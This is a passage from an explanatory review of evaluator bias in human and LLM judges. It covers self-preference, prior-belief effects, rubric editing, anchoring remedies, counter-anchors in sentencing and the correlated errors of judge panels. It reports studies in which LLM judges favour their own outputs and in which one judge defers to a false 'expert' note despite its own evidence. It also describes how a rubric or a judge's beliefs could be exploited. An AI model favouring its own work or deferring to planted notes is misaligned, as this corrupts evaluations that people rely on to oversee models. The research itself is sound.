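| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On LiveCodeBench, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. It seldom passed faulty code by other models, so even a modest number of mistakes about its own code produced its ratio of 20. On IFEval, the ratio was clearly above 1 for only two of the twelve judges, and GPT-5's result was too uncertain to show any bias.

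GPT-5 is also a strong programmer, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared code that was about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but gpt-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group. So difficulty may explain much of gpt-oss-120B's apparent self-preference, but not GPT-5's.

Some of the remaining self-preference may come from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program may misunderstand it the same way when it checks the program. This could also explain why an earlier experiment, in which models only selected ready-made sentences, found almost no self-preference without labels. A clearer rubric wouldn't correct such a mistake, but running the program or using a judge that doesn't share the misunderstanding could.

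On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 compared with the reference scores, after allowing for its general strictness. The small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. A 4-point bonus could decide which of two leading models ranks first. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals increased self-preference more than criteria about accuracy did, and so did criteria that describe a fault and deduct marks for it.

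Rubrics still have advantages. On IFEval, judges showed much stronger self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they checked each answer against criteria. Self-preference was slightly stronger when they checked one criterion at a time than when they checked the whole list at once. An operator may have to accept that small increase, because separate calls stop the criteria from interfering with each other.

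### When a judge's beliefs override the criterion

Prior beliefs can also affect LLM judges that have a clear criterion. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, built a set of 27,756 persuasive arguments on subjective topics, harmful ideas and misinformation. They told models to judge only the rhetoric, but the models gave higher scores to bare assertions that matched their trained beliefs than to well-crafted arguments for the other side.

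In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, judges overrated arguments that matched their own beliefs. The researchers found the same problem in essay grading and debate judging.

In Ebersole's experiment, committing to a standard in advance removed the influence of people's beliefs about child care. Here, the researchers fixed the criterion in the instructions, and the models' beliefs still affected the scores. The tests differ because Ebersole's participants chose their own standard, while the models were given one. But giving a judge a criterion doesn't guarantee that the criterion determines the score. An operator can check whether a judge's beliefs affect its scores by having it score equally well-written arguments for opposite conclusions.

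An interested party may be able to exploit this bias without access to the rubric. A debater who argues for a position the judge model already accepts could start with an advantage, and rewording the "persuasiveness" criterion, however carefully, might not remove it.

### Edits that bring a judge closer to people

Judges are sensitive to wording and numbering, so whoever runs an evaluation may want to improve the rubric before making it final. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several rubric edits on student essays and on chatbots' attempts to follow instructions. The human raters had used the original rubrics, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B received edited versions.

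They measured the judge's agreement with the human raters using Kendall's tau, which compares how the judge and the raters order every pair of essays. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a tau of 0.5 would mean that they agree on 75% of pairs. The table gives the average tau across five qualities, such as organisation and word choice, for one set of argumentative essays.

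| Judge | All criteria in one call | One criterion per call | One per call, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |

Adding three examples and more context improved GPT-4o on all five qualities, but only to roughly the level Llama had reached without them. Llama did no better with the additions, and did significantly worse on three of the qualities. Overall, Huynh and colleagues conclude that representative examples, extra context and changes that reduce position effects tend to increase human agreement, while more complex rubrics tend to decrease it. The Llama results are a good reason to test each edit on the judge that will be used.

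Huynh and colleagues found that AI judges matched human ratings better when the human raters agreed with each other. If two examiners disagree about an essay, an AI judge can't match both, however good the rubric is.

### More agreement between judges, but not with people

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to improve a rubric without human ratings, which are expensive. They reasoned that judges disagree where a rubric is ambiguous, so clarifying the disputed clauses might improve the rubric.

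They used five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Opus also served as the editor. The procedure had three main steps:

1. The editor divided each rubric into small clauses, except on HealthBench, which already had separate criteria.
2. The judges gave a verdict on every clause for a development set containing about a fifth of the cases, and Han and Kim ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed.
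3. The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses after seeing the cases that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. It rewrote no more than half the clauses for any one quality, and never more than five.

Some rewritten clauses also included examples of clear passes or failures. To test whether the choice of clauses mattered, Han and Kim had the editor rewrite the same number of other clauses in the same way. They fixed the hypotheses, the edited rubrics and the statistical tests before the main evaluation, which took 129,770 requests to the judges.

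They measured inter-judge agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The table compares the clarified rubrics with the originals.

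| Dataset | Change in inter-judge agreement (95% interval) | Change in human agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, news summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR, everyday dialogue | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with the human experts. The interval makes it unlikely that agreement with the experts rose by much more than 0.02. Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between judges by 0.074 more than rewriting the other clauses did, so disagreement was a useful guide to where the judges read the rubric differently.

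Neither of the other datasets showed a clear effect. The drop in human agreement on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the study's nine tests. Only 15% of the HealthBench cases used a rewritten criterion, so a change in those cases could easily have had little effect on the overall figure. The judges on USR already agreed fairly well on several qualities.

Judges can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. Suppose a clause has two meanings, and the human raters all use the first. Three of the five judges also use the first, and two use the second, so 4 of the 10 pairs of judges agree. If the editor rewrites the clause to express the second meaning, all 10 pairs agree, but no judge agrees with the humans. The editor can't know which meaning to choose because it isn't given the human ratings.

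The experiment gave slight evidence that this happened. On all three datasets, human agreement was slightly lower after the editor clarified disputed clauses than after it rewrote the others. None of the differences was significant, though the one on SummEval came very close (−0.022, with an interval from −0.043 to just above zero).

Three of the judges and the editor were Claude models, which may have helped the editor write clauses that most of the panel would read the same way. The other two judges were small models from other companies. The same edits might increase agreement less on a more varied panel.

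Preliminary checks also showed that two judges can agree on a wrong verdict because they make the same mistake with a negatively worded criterion, a problem that more consensus wouldn't solve. An answer meets one medical criterion only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer broke this rule, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation.

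### Choosing, freezing and checking a rubric

Someone who doesn't gain from the result should make the final decision on the criteria. When that isn't possible, the organiser can ask a rival party to write a second rubric and check whether the same candidate wins under both. If the winner changes, the result depends on the choice of criteria, and people need to debate that choice openly. With LLM judges, the organiser should also not let a model under evaluation write or edit the rubric.

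The best time to freeze the rubric is after a trial on practice cases and before the real cases arrive. The trial can reveal ambiguous clauses while nobody knows whom a correction would help. Han and Kim followed this order, revising clauses on development cases and then evaluating them on other cases.

A commitment to fixed criteria has to bind whoever can change them. In hiring, that may be the evaluator, who can't forget a favourite candidate. An LLM judge receives a rubric with each case, so the greater danger is an operator who tries several rubrics and keeps the one with the most convenient result. If the operator finds a flaw after freezing the rubric, they can correct it, judge every case again and publish both sets of results. A human panel that already knows the candidates would find this much harder.

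To validate a rubric, the organiser needs evidence from outside the panel of judges. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean. The people who supply those ratings also need to be independent, or an interested party could gain influence by choosing the examples. Cases with known answers are also useful, especially for criteria containing "not".

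*LLJ Cards* asks users of LLM judges to disclose who funded the evaluation, what the criteria miss, whether anyone changed the criteria after tuning the judge, and when the tuning stopped. Without that information, people who read the results can't tell a rubric fixed in advance from the last of twenty attempts.

If an organiser publishes the full rubric in advance, candidates can write answers that satisfy its wording but lack the quality it is meant to measure. The organiser can avoid this by first publishing only a digital fingerprint of the rubric (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text) and releasing the rubric after the evaluation. Han and Kim recorded a fingerprint of their sealed plan and listed each change with a date and a reason, but they registered the plan themselves. A fingerprint is more convincing if an outside body records the date of receipt, because otherwise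 an organiser could create one after seeing the results.

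## Trials of warnings, second estimates, opposing numbers and panels

Blind evaluation and criteria fixed in advance are both safeguards applied before an evaluator sees anything that could sway the verdict. Often the evaluator can't avoid seeing a suggested number. Jurors hear the plaintiff's demand in open court, and auditors can't check the client's figures without reading them. Other remedies are meant to limit the number's effect after the evaluator has seen it.

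### Warnings, objections and evidence

Telling people to ignore a number is easy but has a poor record. American judges still followed settlement figures after being reminded that the law forbade using them, and neither attempt to replicate Epley and Gilovich's result on warnings found an effect.

Asking people for objections to the number seems to work better. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer had car experts value a used car after hearing a high or low price. The price had less influence on experts who were first asked to "consider the opposite" by giving reasons why it might be wrong. This agrees with Chapman and Johnson's results. But asking for objections may also suggest to people that the number is wrong. If so, it would turn them away from sound numbers too, and would suit a plaintiff's demand better than a colleague's honest mark.

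Kapetanovic and colleagues had mixed results with a warning and with step-by-step reasoning for LLM judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine remedies on five judges. The study covered biases towards formatting, length, position and a model's own family, but not suggested scores, so it is only indirect evidence about anchors. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the correct or human ones. MT-Bench contains pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. The "combined" remedy asks the judge for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order and declares a tie if the two verdicts differ.

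| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar, plain | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

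The combined remedy clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash on MT-Bench, but it lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 13 points. The rule about ties explains much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a judge that declares a tie when it can't decide has a fair chance of being right, whereas on LLMBar a tie is always wrong. A remedy can therefore look good or bad depending on how many close cases the test contains.

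Step-by-step reasoning was safer, since it didn't lower any judge's result on either benchmark, but it removed only part of the bias. Soumik measured the preference for formatted text as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for a plain version with the same content. Reasoning reduced this difference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests a stricter method. The judge first writes notes on each text under four criteria and quotes the passages that support them. It can't change these notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and verdict on them alone.

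Most of the tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. Labels attributed one to an LLM and the other to older summarising software. After the judges gave a verdict, the researchers swapped the labels and asked again. With an ordinary prompt, five small open models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Telling them only to reason through the four criteria hardly helped (76% to 82%), but the evidence-first protocol reduced the rate to between 5% and 22%.

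That is a large improvement, but the protocol also made the judges much more likely to declare a tie. Without labels, they called the paraphrases equal 82% to 94% of the time, compared with almost never under the ordinary prompt. A tie was correct here, but a judge that always declared a tie would also have passed the reversed-label test. The protocol still needs to be tested on pairs where one text is better and the label favours the other. Locking the notes also deliberately makes it hard for the judge to revise its assessment, and the prompt already contains the first labels when the judge writes those notes. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

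The evidence-first protocol did help their judges resist another kind of manipulation. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judgments shifted towards it by 2 percentage points or less under this protocol, compared with 4 to 11 points under the ordinary prompt. Reasoning through the criteria made the shift slightly larger, at 9 to 14 points, perhaps because a judge that has to comment on completeness can mistake length for detail.

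Collecting evidence doesn't help if the judge then defers to someone else. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies AI judges that can check results with software tools. In its main example, a program had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. When the prompt included a false note from an "expert" pre-screening, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it. This is one illustrative case, but it shows why a protocol has to require judges to base their verdict on the evidence as well as collect it.

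### Several estimates from one evaluator

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showed in 2008 that the average of two guesses by the same person can be more accurate than either guess, an effect known as the "crowd within". In Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig's version, people assume their first answer was wrong and think about why before giving another, which amounts to considering the opposite of their own estimate. These methods are meant to improve accuracy in general. If a suggested number has made both guesses too high, their average will also be too high.

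*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* adapted the idea for language models by asking for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol put the probability that a keen birdwatcher was also a long-haul truck driver at 2%. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. The five estimates are hardly independent, because the model has the earlier ones in its context when it writes the next.

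The effect on anchoring varied by model. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while the index for gpt-oss-120B rose from 0.04 to 0.20. A preregistered test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no clear change. The figures for Qwen and gpt-oss are descriptive, but the pattern is plausible. Giving several estimates makes a model that copies the suggested number name alternatives, which can only reduce its anchoring. But a model that already has a good answer must name values it would otherwise have rejected, some of which may be closer to the suggested number.

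The same problem appeared when a prompt stated that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so that the right answer was 100%. Averaging five estimates increased gpt-oss-120B's error by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, any variation among the five lowers the average. LLM judges face a similar risk near the top of a marking scale, because any score below 5 lowers the average for a text that deserves 5 out of 5.

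A follow-up experiment tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights increased the average error on probability problems by 2.75 points. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the request had altered the estimates. A small pilot with GPT-4o-mini suggests that order matters too. Its average error was 10.9 points with a single estimate, 19.3 with five estimates in any order, and 7.3 when it gave its best estimate first and then five more in ascending order. Each figure comes from only four problems.

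The operator of an LLM judge can also get repeated estimates by running the same prompt several times. The runs are independent, so this removes random variation. It doesn't remove the effect of a suggestion in the prompt, because every run contains it. The drops in score that Kapetanovic and colleagues found were already averages over hundreds of runs.

### A number from the other side

In court, the usual answer to one side's demand is a counter-anchor, a rival number from the other side. In German criminal cases, the prosecution and the defence each propose a sentence, so judges hear two numbers. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, had 475 law students read reports, witness statements and the relevant law, then sentence a man who had killed another in a bar by hitting him over the head with a bottle. The researchers varied both demands and their order. All figures in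 the table are in months.

| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first | Standard deviation (prosecution first / defence first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 | 14 / 21 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 | 27 / 26 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 31 / 28 |

The prosecution's and defence's demands both affected the sentence, and their order made no detectable difference. Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's demand added about 0.37. A defence lawyer could therefore offset an extra year in the prosecution's demand by asking for about ten months less.

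The first and last rows have the same midpoint, 90 months, and similar average sentences, but individual sentences varied more when the demands were further apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that the two numbers pulled different people in different directions. An extreme counter-anchor may therefore restore a fair average while making each defendant's sentence less predictable. The experiment also can't show whether the average was fair, because every group heard at least one demand before sentencing the man.

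These demands came from people with a role in the case, so the students may have treated them as two informed opinions rather than arbitrary numbers. It is also unclear what happens when the defence asks for an acquittal. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that German defence lawyers get one closing statement, and that those who ask for an acquittal may give up the benefit of naming a low number.

In a real trial, the side that speaks second has already heard the other side's demand. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) found in *The Last Word in Court* that the prosecution's demand pulled the defence's recommendation towards it. Imhoff and Nickolaus could not observe this because they set both demands themselves. By their estimates, a prosecutor who asks for 48 months more adds about 14 months to the sentence. If this also leads the defence to ask for 12 months more than it otherwise would,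 the total increase is about 18 months. Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that experienced, well-prepared lawyers would make this mistake, but experience has not reliably protected people elsewhere. A defence lawyer can avoid the problem by writing down a number before the prosecution speaks.

Pooled results on counter-anchors conflict. Bystranowski and colleagues expected a defendant's counteroffer to be a fairly weak anchor, partly because of earlier work by Campbell and colleagues, but still to reduce the effect of the main anchor. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the average effect was smaller with a counter-anchor (*d* of 0.40) than without one (0.63). In studies that compared high with low anchors, it was larger with a counter-anchor (1.18 against 0.84). These averages come from different studies with different cases, so the counter-anchor may not have caused either difference.

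The second comparison may also be the wrong test of whether a reply helps the defendant. If a low counteroffer takes $100,000 off every award, jurors who heard a high demand might award $400,000 instead of $500,000, and those who heard a low demand $100,000 instead of $200,000. The defendant is better off in both cases, but the gap between the groups is still $300,000, so an effect size based on that gap would not show that the reply had helped.

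An operator could give an LLM judge two opposing scores in the same way, but they might not cancel out if the judge reacts to the mere presence of an earlier score, as GPT-4.1 seemed to on the creative-writing text. Running the judge once with each score alone would at least show how much the size of the score matters.

### Panels

A panel removes errors that differ from one evaluator to the next. Suppose every judge's score contains the same pull, *b*, from a suggestion, plus an independent error with variance *s*². The expected squared error of the average of *k* judges is

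*b*² + *s*² / *k*.

If a leftover score lowers every judge's mark by 0.5 points and *s* is 0.6, a single judge has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.36, or 0.61. With nine judges, this falls to 0.25 + 0.04, or 0.29, but no number of judges can bring it below 0.25. The larger panel also looks more trustworthy, because its average hardly changes when the evaluation is repeated.

Real judges differ in how strongly a suggestion sways them, so averaging a panel's scores can dilute the influence of its most suggestible members. But the eight models that graded texts with a low earlier score in the prompt lowered their scores by an average of about 0.25 points on the five-point scale, so a panel that averaged all eight would have marked the texts down by the same amount.

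Human evaluators make many independent errors that a panel can remove. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* cites a 2014 experiment at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted, so adding reviewers should help.

LLM judges more often make the same mistakes on the same cases. The usual measure of this is the effective number of judges,

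effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If *r* is 0, every judge counts fully. If *r* is 1, the whole panel is worth one judge. However many judges join, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this measure to nine models from seven companies. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used the same measure on choosing the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used it on labelling products for online shops.

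| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such case would be expected by chance. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones (90.9% correct versus 63.1%), but their 9.1% error rate was far above the roughly 0.02% expected from nine independent judges.

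Some of these shared errors may come from sentences that people also found ambiguous, but ambiguity can't be the main reason, because the effective number was only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth four to six independent votes on the same tasks. Kohli drew each answer at random from the pooled responses, so the estimate can't capture mistakes that particular annotators share, for example because they had the same training.

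Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between them only slightly in Kohli's panel, from an average of about 0.44 for models from the same company to 0.39 for models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (0.53 against 0.34), where many of the 21 judges were the same models with different prompts. Adding a new model therefore usually helps a panel more than adding a new prompt. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation among Kohli's judges to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, so a technique that helps a single judge can still weaken a panel.

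Whether a panel is worth using depends on whether the alternative is its best member or an average one. Kohli's panel was barely better than its best member (71.8%), and on a second set of sentences it was clearly worse (77.7% against 84.2%). But an operator often doesn't know in advance which judge is best, and the panel beat the average member, which was right about 67.5% of the time. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge despite its low effective number.

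A panel can gain more if its members look for different things. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten judges a different quality to score, such as truthfulness or clarity. The average of their scores explained 50% of the variation in overall ratings, compared with 35% for the best single judge and 58% for a model trained to combine the scores. The overall ratings came from models playing 14 kinds of people, so human ratings might give a different result.

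The trained model was also less affected than the simple average when the researchers distorted the judges' scores, for instance by making them too harsh or too generous. The share that the simple average explained fell by up to 40%. But a trained combination must be trained on reliable ratings, and it may not correct a bias that appears only when a prompt contains a suggestion.

Averaging can also hide a legitimate minority view. In the Thai bar exam study, where the marking rules were clear, the examiners agreed with each other about as well as the LLM judges did. But when an answer left out the decisive section of the law, 22 of 26 models marked close to the two more lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the third, who was much stricter. Adding more models of the same kind would probably not recover the strict reading, even though a qualified examiner had applied it.
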